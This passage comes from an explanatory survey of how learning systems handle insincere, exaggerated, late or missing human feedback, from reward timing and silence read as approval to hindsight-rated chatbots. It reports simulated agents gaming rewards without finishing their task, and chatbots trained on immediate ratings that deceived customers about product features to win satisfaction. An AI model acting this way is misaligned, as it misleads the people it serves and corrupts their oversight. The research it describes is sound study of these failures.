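A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others say. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate either always follows one particular voter or always chooses between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly if everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does badly if both options are poor.

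Their solution gives up a little of each goal. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows for error by planning for the worst case within the plausible range. A rater can still gain slightly by lying because the estimates are imprecise, but the limit on her gain halves each time the number of answers per rater quadruples. With many raters and many answers from each, the result approaches the best one for the group.

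This escapes the 1/k limit only by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. A chatbot that could become warmer only by becoming less accurate would violate that assumption. The method is also designed for people who misreport their wishes to get what they want, and the paper does not test it on real raters.

### Answers given without belief

A careless rater may have no belief about which answer is better, so she is insincere without intending to deceive. If she clicks at random, a learner that keeps a trust value for each rater will learn to ignore her ratings. She does more harm if she always picks the longer answer to save time, because the learner may learn to predict that people prefer long answers.

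Developers can try to detect such raters or give them a reason to pay attention. Many chatbots ask unvetted users which of two answers they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses differences in performance between models to estimate the quality of a user's choices, and filters or weights them accordingly. Payment is harder to get right, because a developer who knew the correct answers would not need the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check them. The simplest pays a rater when her answer matches someone else's. This discourages random clicking, but it also gives a rater with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. The Bayesian truth serum reduces this problem by also asking people to predict others' answers, and paying more for answers that are more common than predicted.

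### Exaggerating to make a point

A robot has spilled coffee twice this month, and its owner says "you always spill the coffee". She knows the literal sentence is false, but she believes what she means by it, which is that the robot spills coffee too often. Whether she is insincere depends on which of these counts as what she said. Unlike a liar, though, she does not want the robot to believe something false. She expects it to discount the exaggeration and would correct it if it didn't, so she is better described as sincere but not literal.

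But some well-meant exaggerations are lies. A parent who says that one sweet will make a child's teeth fall out wants the child to believe it, even if only for the child's good. The block-stacking learner cannot tell which exaggerations are lies.

Rewards and punishments can also be sincere without being literal. Ho, in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. After each step, they responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few delicious treats. Like the teachers in the experiment that Cederborg reviews, they tended to reward a loop overall. Of the 39, 36 would have given a dog more reward than punishment for a six-step loop through the garden and back along the path. They knew that dogs like treats, since 92% said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing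 at all. They seem to have used treats to mean "that step was right".

In a later experiment, some dogs treated the feedback they learned from as a comment on their latest step, and others treated it as a reward to collect. The dogs that treated it as a comment learned the route better. Many of the reward collectors found ways to earn treats without entering the house, such as walking back and forth on the path, and their trainers kept rewarding the same steps. These dogs made a random move 20% of the time, which may have hidden what they were doing.

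In a further experiment, the dogs always did what they had learned to do. Some trainers then noticed that their dog was chasing treats and gave it fewer for the steps along the way. Of the 30 people who trained one kind of reward collector, 21 got it to walk straight to the house at least once, but only 2 of 30 did so with a reward collector that started out expecting large rewards everywhere. All 31 people who trained one of the dogs that took feedback as comments succeeded.

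A learner can also make the opposite mistake of finding a hidden message where there is none. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a *literal* teacher, who just does the task well, with a *pedagogic* teacher, who does it in the way that teaches the most. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

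The robot starts out undecided about whether grass is allowed, then sees its teacher take the pavement. Its belief that grass is allowed falls to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic. If the robot mistakes a pedagogic teacher for a literal one, it is less sure than it could be, but its belief still moves in the right direction. If it mistakes a literal teacher for a pedagogic one, it may become certain of something false.

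Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one. They rank the four combinations from best to worst:

1. a pedagogic teacher with a robot that assumes she is pedagogic
2. a pedagogic teacher with a robot that assumes she is literal
3. a literal teacher with a robot that assumes she is literal
4. a literal teacher with a robot that assumes she is pedagogic

Each robot responds optimally to the teacher it assumes, so the first combination is at least as good as the second, and the third is at least as good as the fourth. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic teacher, by definition, teaches a literal-minded robot at least as well as a literal teacher does.

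That last step limits how far the ranking applies to exaggeration. Ho's trainers wanted to teach, but their treats misled the dogs that took them at face value, so the trainers were not pedagogic in this sense. Interpreting a teacher literally is safer only if her teaching also works on a learner who takes it literally.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on recordings of 60 people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, where any colour could be dangerous. Half of them knew that another person would learn from their route. The robot had to infer which colours were dangerous. As predicted, it did worse when it assumed that literal routes were meant to teach than when it took teaching routes literally. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that took them literally did slightly better than the one that assumed they were teaching, but the difference was not statistically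 significant.

One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the model predicts. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of those trying to teach, while the literal model better described 90% of the others. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed pedagogic teachers fell to 90%, and the literal robot was hardly affected. This explains only part of the gap. Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour did not help, and the researchers show that a model that predicts behaviour better can still lead to worse guesses about what people want. They suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach. Ho's trainers also taught reward-collecting dogs better when the dogs' behaviour clearly showed what they had learned.

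## Late and premature corrections

An honest teacher who knows the task can still mislead a learner by giving feedback at the wrong time. If a correction comes late, the learner may apply it to an action that was right. A teacher who gives feedback too early may approve an action before its harm appears.

Some lateness is unavoidable. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a typical gap of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and a person's feedback on it. The delay does no harm if the learner waits for comments after each move, as the block-stacking learner does. But a robot that acts ten times a second has taken two to eight more actions by the time the feedback arrives. Suppose a robot lawnmower drifts towards a flower bed and then steers away, and its owner presses "no" half a second after the drift. If the mower applies the press to its latest action, it learns that steering away from flower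 beds is wrong.

### Dividing the blame among recent actions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this delay when they introduced TAMER, the learner that predicts how much feedback each action will earn. The designer first chooses a function f(x) that describes how likely a press is to come x seconds after the event the teacher means. An action that began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₂ seconds before it then gets a share of the press, called its *credit*:

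credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₂ to x = t₁

An action's credit is the probability that the teacher meant that action, so the credits of all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, because they assume that nobody reacts faster than that.

If every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, each of the six actions in the mower's window gets a credit of 1/6. The two latest actions, including the turn away from the flower bed, get none. The mower then compares the press with the feedback it predicted for this mixture of actions, and adjusts its prediction for each action in proportion to its credit. Its prediction for the drift falls a sixth as much as it would if the drift got all the credit.

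The other five actions in the window get the same blame, although they were harmless. This usually evens out over many presses, because harmless actions also get credit from the owner's approvals at other times, while drifting towards the flower bed does not. But if the mower always slows down just before it drifts, slowing down gets blamed every time too, and more presses can't separate the two.

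Knox and Stone's calculation assumes that each press concerns a single action. They expect this assumption to be wrong sometimes but to do little damage, since the learner spreads the credit across actions anyway. Teachers also press several times in a row. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the calculation that adds up each action's shares of all the presses. An action with a third of one "good" and a quarter of the next gets 7/12.

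Knox and Stone tested the method on a simulated car that had to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to comment on each one, so the researchers spread the credit for each press evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it. Nineteen people trained cars for 20 attempts at a time. On average, their cars needed less total time than two versions of a standard algorithm that practised without a teacher, though the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the better version. The result shows that people can train a fast-moving learner this way, but the researchers did not test a TAMER car that ignored the delay, so it is unclear how much the credit calculation helped.

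### Crediting a whole stretch of behaviour

COACH, the method that treats feedback as a comment on whether an action was better than usual, handles delay differently. MacGlashan and colleagues used it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. The robot applied each press to the action it had taken six steps earlier, 0.198 seconds before. That is the fast end of the human range, so for most presses it is too recent. To reach further back, COACH also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of past actions in which older ones gradually fade:

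new trace = λ × old trace + entry for the action taken six steps ago

Each button press changes the learner's behaviour in proportion to this trace. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old actions fade from it. The trainer had three buttons, worth +1, −1 and +4. For the +1 and −1 buttons, λ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. For the +4 button, λ was 0.9999, so the weight took almost four minutes to halve.

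The table compares these traces with the TAMER learner that the researchers ran on the same robot. That learner spread the credit for each press evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The weights are relative to the highest-weighted action and exclude COACH's adjustment for how common each action is.

| Time since the action | TAMER | COACH, +1 or −1 | COACH, +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
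| 0.3 seconds | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 seconds | 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 2 seconds | 0 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

In TAMER, the credits reflect uncertainty about which single action the teacher meant. COACH's long trace lets her reward a whole sequence at once. MacGlashan and colleagues used this to train a robot with a technique from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4 once. This rewarded turning to the cylinder, driving towards it and stopping in front of it, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this, as the researchers expected, because its window is too short to cover the sequence.

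A long trace applies each reward to many earlier actions, which makes it both useful and risky. Because training took less than two minutes, a +4 also rewarded most of what the robot had done since the start, including its mistakes. The researcher who trained the robot knew when to use the button, but an owner who pressed it out of enthusiasm could undo earlier corrections.

### What it costs to ignore the delay

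Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, measured what happens when a learner treats late feedback as immediate. Their simulated learner navigated a 64-square maze, receiving a reward of 1 at the goal and losing 0.01 for every step. A simulated teacher also said "good" when a step brought the learner closer to the goal and "bad" otherwise. In some runs, the teacher's comment arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time.

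A learner that added the teacher's comments to its reward as they arrived learned faster than one without a teacher when the comments were immediate. When the comments were delayed, the two did about equally well. Arakawa and colleagues write that delayed feedback can have entirely negative effects on a learner that ignores the delay, but their maze results support only the weaker claim that ignoring the delay can make a teacher useless.

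A rough calculation shows why such a short delay matters. Suppose that half of the learner's steps are good, that good and bad steps come in random order, and that the learner applies each comment to its latest step. The comment is meant for that step 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time it is meant for an earlier step, and it is right about the latest one by luck half the time. With the delay, a perfect teacher's comments are therefore right 65% of the time. By the formula for counting approvals in the section on mistaken teachers, the learner would need about 26 comments to be 99% sure about a step, when one immediate comment would have been enough.

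The problem gets worse as the learner improves. If 90% of its steps are good, most late comments are approvals of earlier good steps. When it makes a mistake, the chance that the next comment is "bad" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. A learner that goes by the majority of comments would treat the mistake as a good step.

DQN-TAMER, Arakawa and colleagues' method, learned well despite the delay. It keeps two estimates of how good each action is, one from the reward and one from the teacher's comments, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum. Each comment counts towards several recent steps. The weight on the teacher's estimate shrinks by 0.01% with every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps and the learner ends up relying on the reward. The method learned well even though its designers gave it a wrong model of the delay, in which a comment was equally likely to be zero, one or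 two steps late, so a rough guess at the delay was enough in this maze. However, the learner could fall back on a reliable reward, which a household robot that learns only from its owner does not have. Deep TAMER, which learned from comments alone, did particularly badly in the maze when comments were rare.

Another way to shorten the delay is to read reactions that people don't have to express deliberately. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to use brain signals. When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later and a positive one after 200 to 500 milliseconds. These signals are noisy, so software sometimes misreads them. Arakawa and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a camera to read their trainer's face while a toy car learned a maze. The system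 mistook approval for disapproval, or the reverse, about 15% of the time. The car still learned, but this was a demonstration, not a controlled test. Such methods remove some errors about which action the teacher meant but add errors about whether she approved.

### When a late correction comes with a reason

A teacher who explains her corrections may give them seconds or minutes late, because she has to notice the mistake first. Appelgren and Lascarides point out that the teacher in the tower task may also overestimate what the learner knows. If she assumes that it can tell red from blue, she expects it to understand that her remark about red blocks concerns an earlier move. A learner that doesn't know the colours applies the remark to its latest move instead.

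Their 2021 learner allows for this, because it observes the correction but has to infer whether it fits the latest move. Suppose it expects the same error rates as in the section on inconsistent teachers, 10% missed corrections and 5% false ones, and thinks there is a 20% chance that its latest move was a mistake. If the teacher corrects it, Bayes' rule gives

P(mistake | correction) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 = 82%

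If she says nothing, it gives

P(mistake | silence) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 = 2.6%

With an ideal teacher, the two answers would be 100% and 0%. With a teacher who makes each kind of error 25% of the time, a correction would raise the probability of a mistake only to 43%, so the learner would still think its move was probably right.

The researchers compared this learner with the original, which trusts the teacher, on 50 sets of rules, as in their 2020 test. They counted every mistake, including those the simulated teacher missed.

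In the first experiment, the teacher's only errors were missed *indirect* violations, moves that broke no rule themselves but left another block with nowhere to go. Appelgren and Lascarides think people will miss these most often, because spotting them means thinking through all the moves that could follow. The teacher missed 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of them. Both learners made more mistakes overall than with a perfect teacher, partly because some of their errors went uncorrected. But by the end they were making new mistakes at about the same rate as with a perfect teacher, even when she missed every indirect violation. The two learners did equally well. A teacher who only misses errors never makes a false correction, so the trusting learner was right to believe every correction.

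The second experiment used the teacher from the section on inconsistent teachers, who missed direct violations and corrected good moves. This teacher did much more harm, and on some sets of rules the trusting learner failed almost completely. The learner that allowed for errors also did worse than with a perfect teacher, but rarely by as much.

The two experiments suggest that false corrections do more damage than missed ones, but the second teacher both made false corrections and missed direct violations instead of indirect ones. The researchers did not test a teacher who missed direct violations but made no false corrections, which would have separated the two effects.

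A late correction combines both errors, because the teacher misses a mistake when it happens and then corrects a later move that was right. In the simulation, the two kinds of error occurred independently, so a false correction gave no information about earlier moves. A real late correction is evidence that an earlier move was wrong. The 2021 learner can infer that a correction doesn't fit its latest move, but it doesn't search for the earlier move that the correction was meant for. It therefore avoids learning something false but loses the information about the original mistake.

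A learner could recover the lost lesson by combining the two approaches in this section, spreading a correction over recent moves as TAMER does and using the teacher's reason to choose between them. Suppose the learner puts a red block on a yellow one and then a green block on a purple one, and hears "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks". From experience, it expects 80% of corrections to concern the latest move and 20% the one before. It knows the colours fairly well, so it thinks that the remark has a 2% chance of fitting the latest move and a 90% chance of fitting the earlier one. The probability that she meant the earlier move is then

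(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.196 = 92%

A bare "no" would have left the learner 80% sure that the teacher meant the latest move. These numbers are invented. The method would help least at the start, when the learner doesn't yet know the colours and most needs the correction.

### The best moment to speak

By the strict definition, a timely teacher corrects an error as soon as the learner makes it, but it often takes a moment to become clear that something is an error. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, studied recordings in which an instructor talked someone through a practical task, such as making coffee, while watching through a camera the person wore. For each unprompted remark, annotators marked the first sign that help might be needed, the point when there was enough evidence for it, and the last point when it would still be useful.

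Imagine someone who is about to put salt in a cake instead of sugar. Her hand moves towards the salt, she picks up the jar two seconds later, and she pours it four seconds after that. In Zhao and colleagues' scoring formula, a warning is worth 1 if it comes just as she picks up the jar. If it comes earlier, its value is

1 − 0.7 × (share of the two seconds still to go)²

If it comes later, its value is

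√cos(90° × share of the four seconds already gone)

A short delay lowers a warning's score only slightly, but a long one lowers it a great deal. A warning scores 0.83 if it comes one second before she picks up the jar, 0.84 two seconds after, 0.62 three seconds after, and 0 as the salt goes in.

The researchers chose this shape to match people's judgments. Three of them rated how appropriate it would be to deliver each of 79 remarks from the recordings at six different moments. Even a simple score that fell in a straight line on either side of the best moment correlated better with their ratings (0.83) than a rule that treated every moment in the window as equally good (0.65). The ratings came from only three people, all researchers, and concerned human learners. A machine might need corrections sooner, since it acts faster and may not know which of its actions a remark refers to.

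AI models are beginning to act as teachers, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that they would be poor at correcting in real time. Five AI systems watched the same recordings and had to offer guidance at the right moment. For unprompted remarks that were needed, such as warnings about mistakes, every system averaged below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original instructors scored 0.92 and 0.88 on the two sets of recordings, partly because annotators derived the time windows for guidance from the instructors' own remarks. Still, the systems scored low largely because of poor timing. When the researchers told two of them exactly when to speak, their scores rose from 0.02 to 0.13 and from 0.06 to 0.26.

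### Feedback before the consequences show

Teachers sometimes give their verdict long before the evidence arrives. A customer who asks a shopping chatbot for advice may rate the conversation when it ends, before the product has arrived. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings teach chatbots to mislead people, because the customer has to predict how well the advice will turn out and the chatbot can influence her prediction. The section on mistaken teachers described a similar problem, in which hidden error messages kept a rater from seeing what the assistant had done. The customer can see the whole conversation but doesn't yet know its consequences.

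The researchers measured this in a simulated shop. A chatbot knew the price and eight features of each of three products, and a simulated customer could learn about them only by asking. Her *true utility*, the measure of how well she did, depended on what she bought:

- If she bought nothing, it was 0.
- If the product didn't meet her requirement, it was −1.
- If it did, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Paying 500 when a suitable product cost 400 gave 0.8.

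Suppose she wants a television with an 8K screen and none of the three has one. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she leaves with nothing, a little disappointed. A dishonest one tells her that the first television is 8K, and she buys it and leaves happy. If she rates the conversations right away, she rates the dishonest chatbot higher, although her true utility is −1 instead of 0. She would rate the honest one higher after watching the television for an evening.

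Liang and colleagues first trained chatbots with RLHF on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. As training went on, her satisfaction rose and her true utility fell. In the shop, one model's customers ended with negative utility on average, so they would have been better off buying nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K that two products had it, when neither did.

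One solution is to ask for ratings later, but that is slow, and it means letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A separate language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product does what she needed.
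3. The customer sees the simulated outcome and only then rates the conversation.

The simulation doesn't need to be perfect. In ordinary RLHF, the chatbot can earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. In RLHS, the simulator can determine the outcome without using what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot improve the outcome by describing it more favorably. The chatbot can still benefit from the simulator's fixed mistakes. If the simulator always leaves out fan noise, the chatbot gets good ratings for recommending noisy laptops, and more training will not change that.

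With hindsight, customers' satisfaction and true utility rose together, and their average utility ended above zero. RLHS also improved true utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or gave advice on courses. The researchers also gave the shop chatbots standard tests of truthfulness and related qualities, without further training. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training, while the one trained with hindsight did better, so training in the shop affected their behavior elsewhere.

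All the ratings used in training came from a language model that played the customer, although people in an online study reportedly also did better with RLHS and were more satisfied. The shop was also easy to simulate. Each product had a fixed list of features, so a simulator with access to the list could determine whether the customer would be happy. Nobody has such a list for the effects of a medical treatment or a pension plan, so the simulated outcome would be another prediction, though at least one that the adviser could not exaggerate.

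### Corrections that arrive days later

Delay and hindsight together cause problems when a machine works alone for hours or days. Suppose a program keeps a company's accounts, taking one action every ten seconds for three days, about 26,000 in all. In its first hour, it records one supplier's bills in dollars instead of pounds. On the third evening, the owner sees that the totals are wrong and says "no".

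The program cannot tell from timing alone which action the teacher means. If it spread the correction evenly, each action would get about 0.004% of the blame. If it used COACH's longest trace, the latest action would get about 13 times as much blame as the mistake. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results for future work, since TAMER relies on a teacher who can judge behaviour within a short time.

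A reason helps much more. If the owner says "that supplier bills us in pounds", the program can search for the action that this remark would correct, however long ago it was, provided it has kept a record of what it did. The tower learner uses the same reasoning to connect a remark about red blocks to a particular move.

The program then has to separate what it should learn from what it should redo. Thousands of later entries relied on the wrong figures, but most were correct given the figures the program had. It should not learn to avoid making such entries, but it still has to redo them. The tower learner has a smaller version of this problem when it has to take good blocks off a tower to reach a bad one.

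If the owner had checked the accounts every hour, a correction would have covered at most 360 actions, and the program would have had far fewer to redo. But after one hour there might have been too few bills for the error to stand out, and the totals might have looked plausible. If she had approved them, she would have taught the program that this supplier bills in dollars.

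## Missing corrections and silence read as approval

The owner of the accounting program may never approve its figures at all. She may just say nothing while it works, and many learners treat that as approval. The tower learner could do so because its designers assumed a teacher who notices every error and always mentions it, but people often do neither. Suppose a household robot wipes the worktop, leaves crumbs by the toaster and hears nothing from its owner. Her silence could mean any of these things:

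- *Approval*: she looked at the worktop and is happy with it.
- *Inattention*: she was on the phone and didn't look.
- *Tolerance*: she saw the crumbs but doesn't think they are worth mentioning.
- *Fatigue*: she has corrected the robot nine times today and has given up.
- *Waiting*: she wants to see whether the robot will go back for the crumbs.

Suppose a robot wipes a surface and leaves crumbs, and its teacher says nothing. If she approves, the robot should wipe the same way tomorrow. If she tolerates the crumbs, it can do the same, but she would prefer a better job. If she didn't look, it should conclude nothing from her silence. If she has given up or is waiting to correct it, it did something wrong. A learner that always assumes approval therefore errs only by overrating its own behaviour. More silence won't correct that error and will make the learner more confident.

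### Good enough to leave alone

Some engineers train robots by *intervention*, in which a person watches the robot work and takes the controls when necessary. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assume that the expert leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. The expert may approve of an action or merely tolerate it, so their learner doesn't conclude that an uncorrected action was the best one available.

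The learner sorts each stretch of driving into three groups:

1. The robot's driving until shortly before the expert took over was good enough.
2. Its driving just before she took over was bad.
3. Her own driving is an example to imitate.

It then fits a function that scores each action, with lower scores being better. Good-enough actions must score below a fixed threshold and bad ones above it, and the expert's action must score lower than any alternative in the same situation. The robot drives by picking the action with the lowest score.

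Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. It learned to do so from 1,120 recorded moments of driving, and the expert was in control for only 311 of them. The other 809, or 72%, were labeled solely by when she stepped in, so they required only her attention. A version that learned only from the expert's own driving avoided collisions after 560 moments, 223 of them hers, but its steering was 61% jerkier. It had seen mostly sharp recoveries and had learned nothing from the smooth driving before them. The researchers also prove that a learner can learn to stay within the limits from the timing of interventions alone, for example if the person has only an emergency stop button.

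All this depends on an expert who watches closely and applies a consistent standard, as the researchers trained theirs to do. In simulation, an expert who stepped in too readily wasted effort, because the car rarely got into situations it could learn from. An expert who almost never stepped in taught the car hardly anything. In another simulation, the expert was a trained network that often judged similar-looking scenes differently, which limited how well the learner could do. The researchers think a novice might have a similar effect.

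Ordinary people may also have a looser standard than "good enough". In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. When they left it alone, they may have thought only that it was still making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case.

A learner can instead try to predict when its teacher will step in, as *MILE* (2025) does with a model of human interventions. In a study with a real robot, people intervened about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting no intervention was right 60–70% of the time. The model was more accurate than this baseline and than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. With a good forecast, a learner can tell when silence is informative and when the teacher would have stayed silent anyway.

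### Different habits of silence

Spencer and colleagues give inaction the same meaning for every teacher. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) show in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that people give feedback in many ways, and they object to methods that assume everyone does it the same way. Taylor, Littman and colleagues, from the same group, had earlier reported that some trainers say nothing when an action is right and others say nothing when it is wrong. The group's learners take the trainer's habits into account when interpreting feedback, and interpreting silence accurately can speed up learning significantly.

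What a learner should infer from silence depends on the teacher's habits. For example, one hypothetical teacher praises 80% of right moves and never comments on wrong ones, while another criticises 80% of wrong moves and never comments on right ones. The learner initially thinks its latest move is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the teacher says nothing. With the first teacher, the probability of silence is 0.2 after a right move and 1 after a wrong one, so the probability that the move was right falls to 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%. With the second teacher, it rises to 83%.

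The learner can find out which kind of teacher it has by making moves that it already knows are right. The probability of three silences in a row after such moves is 0.2³, or 0.008, if she praises, and 1 if she criticises. A learner that began by thinking the two equally likely would now be 99% sure that she criticises. In a new task it knows no such moves, so it has to work out the task and the teacher's habit together. Her habit may also change, for instance if she gets tired and stops commenting on anything.

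### When people let a robot fail

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, measured how often people leave a robot alone when they should correct it. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the hole of the same colour, and could push the arm whenever they chose. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. In half of the trials where it was going to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes altogether.

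Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the researchers had fixed its movements in advance and paid everyone the maximum. The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's path showed where it was going, but this did not significantly affect how accurately participants judged whether it needed help. The table shows the published rates.

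| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Would have succeeded unaided | 25% | 75% |
| Missed corrections (share of failures left alone) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections (share of successes corrected) | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite in both rows, expecting people to trust the good robot for too long and to interrupt the poor one without cause. They suggest that people expect a lot of a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

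The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the arm took a direct path or one that showed its goal early, people first pushed the good robot with 14–16% of its path left, and the poor one with 4–5% left. Fatigue doesn't seem to have caused the missed corrections, since people missed more in the first half of the session than in the second. A longer session might have changed this.

### Checking how often silence was wrong

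A learner that hears nothing needs to know how many of the trials people left alone were in fact failures. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and they advise researchers to rely less on silence as an endorsement when the robot is highly competent. These two figures do not follow from the study's design and the rates in the table above. For an average participant, the arithmetic is as follows:

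| Out of 64 trials | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures left alone | 48 × 0.113 = 5.4 | 16 × 0.028 = 0.45 |
| Successes left alone | 16 × 0.98 = 15.7 | 48 × 0.902 = 43.3 |
| Failures among all trials left alone | 5.4 / 21.1 = 26% | 0.45 / 43.7 = 1% |

The researchers calculated a percentage for each participant and then averaged these, which can give a different answer from dividing the averages. If some people missed many more failures than others, the 26% falls to roughly 21%, given the reported spread, but it cannot fall to 4.1%. The lowest possible figure is 8.5%, which would occur if 11.3% of the participants had corrected nothing and everyone else had caught every failure. Three quarters of the trials that the first group left alone would then be failures, and the rest of the participants would bring the average down to 8.5%. The 1% for the good robot probably changes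 little.

One possible explanation is that the paper swaps the two robots' labels in part of its analysis. If people actually missed 2.8% of the poor robot's failures and 11.3% of the good robot's, failures would make up 7.9% of the uncorrected trials with the poor robot and 4.0% with the good one. The published figures are close to these but reversed, at 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. The number of corrected trials also fits this explanation. The paper reports 1,411 with the poor robot and 539 with the good one. The printed rates imply 1,287 and 608, while swapping the missed-correction rates gives 1,409 and 567. The paper mentions no such error, and confirming it would require the original data.

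If the labels are swapped, people missed more failures with the good robot, as the researchers originally predicted. Their explanation would then depend on the unnecessary corrections and the timing.

The advice about silence looks wrong whether the rates are correct as printed or were swapped. Silence was misleading 26% of the time with the poor robot and 1% with the good one if the rates are correct as printed, or about 8% and 4% if they were swapped. The published figures could be right as labelled only if people missed about 1.4% of the poor robot's failures and about 20% of the good robot's, and the reported rates don't match those numbers in either order. The paper's own figures also give the advice only weak support. When the researchers left out each participant's first 32 trials, the shares of misleading silence were 3.1% for the poor robot and 2.5% for the good one, and the difference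 was no longer significant.

A learner that makes many mistakes should trust silence less, because the teacher will miss more of them. Suppose a teacher misses 10% of errors and never corrects a good move. If the learner errs 75% of the time, 23% of its uncorrected moves are wrong. If it errs 5% of the time, about 0.5% of them are wrong. Silence becomes safer to trust as the learner improves, provided that the teacher keeps watching as closely.

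### What users say next

People rarely rate a chatbot's answers, but their next message often shows what they thought of the previous answer. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on these reactions in a game. A person and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person described three to five of them, often over several messages, and the model had to select exactly those. The person might reply "good" or "try again", or go on to describe the next shape.

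After each round of games, the original version of the model reread the conversations and labelled the person's reaction to each move. Its instructions counted moving on to the next stage as a positive reaction. The researchers retrained the player on these labels, and over six rounds its success rate rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of human players. When the researchers brought back the untrained player at the end, it succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement was not just a result of people getting better at explaining.

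Paid workers read a sample of 1,000 messages per round and judged whether the person had been satisfied. By that standard, the model's labels were correct for just over 60% of moves. When it labelled a reaction positive, it was right more than 90% of the time, but only if neutral reactions count as positive too. Its most common mistakes were harmless, since it seldom took a complaint for approval. The best-performing version also learned only from the moves labelled positive, so missing an approval left it with one fewer example but taught it nothing false.

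Moving on is good evidence of approval in this game because the player can see which shapes the model has selected and can't win while one is wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed and then changes the subject may never find out that the date was wrong, or may have given up on the question. Chen and colleagues left out the last move of every game because no message followed it, and they would have had to guess what the player thought.

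### Approvals nobody reads

A *coding agent*, a program that writes and runs software for a user, may ask for permission before doing something risky, such as deleting a file. If the user clicks to approve without reading the request, her approval is no more informative than silence, even though it looks like the explicit "yes" that Appelgren and Lascarides used to avoid interpreting silence.

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 40 are faulty. The user reads one request in four and refuses every faulty one she reads. She refuses 10 actions and approves 990, including 30 faulty ones. An agent that treats every approved action as correct will conclude that 1% of its actions are faulty, when 4% are. An agent with only 10 faulty actions and a user who reads everything would have the same record, so the approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful user with a good agent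 from a careless user with a worse one.

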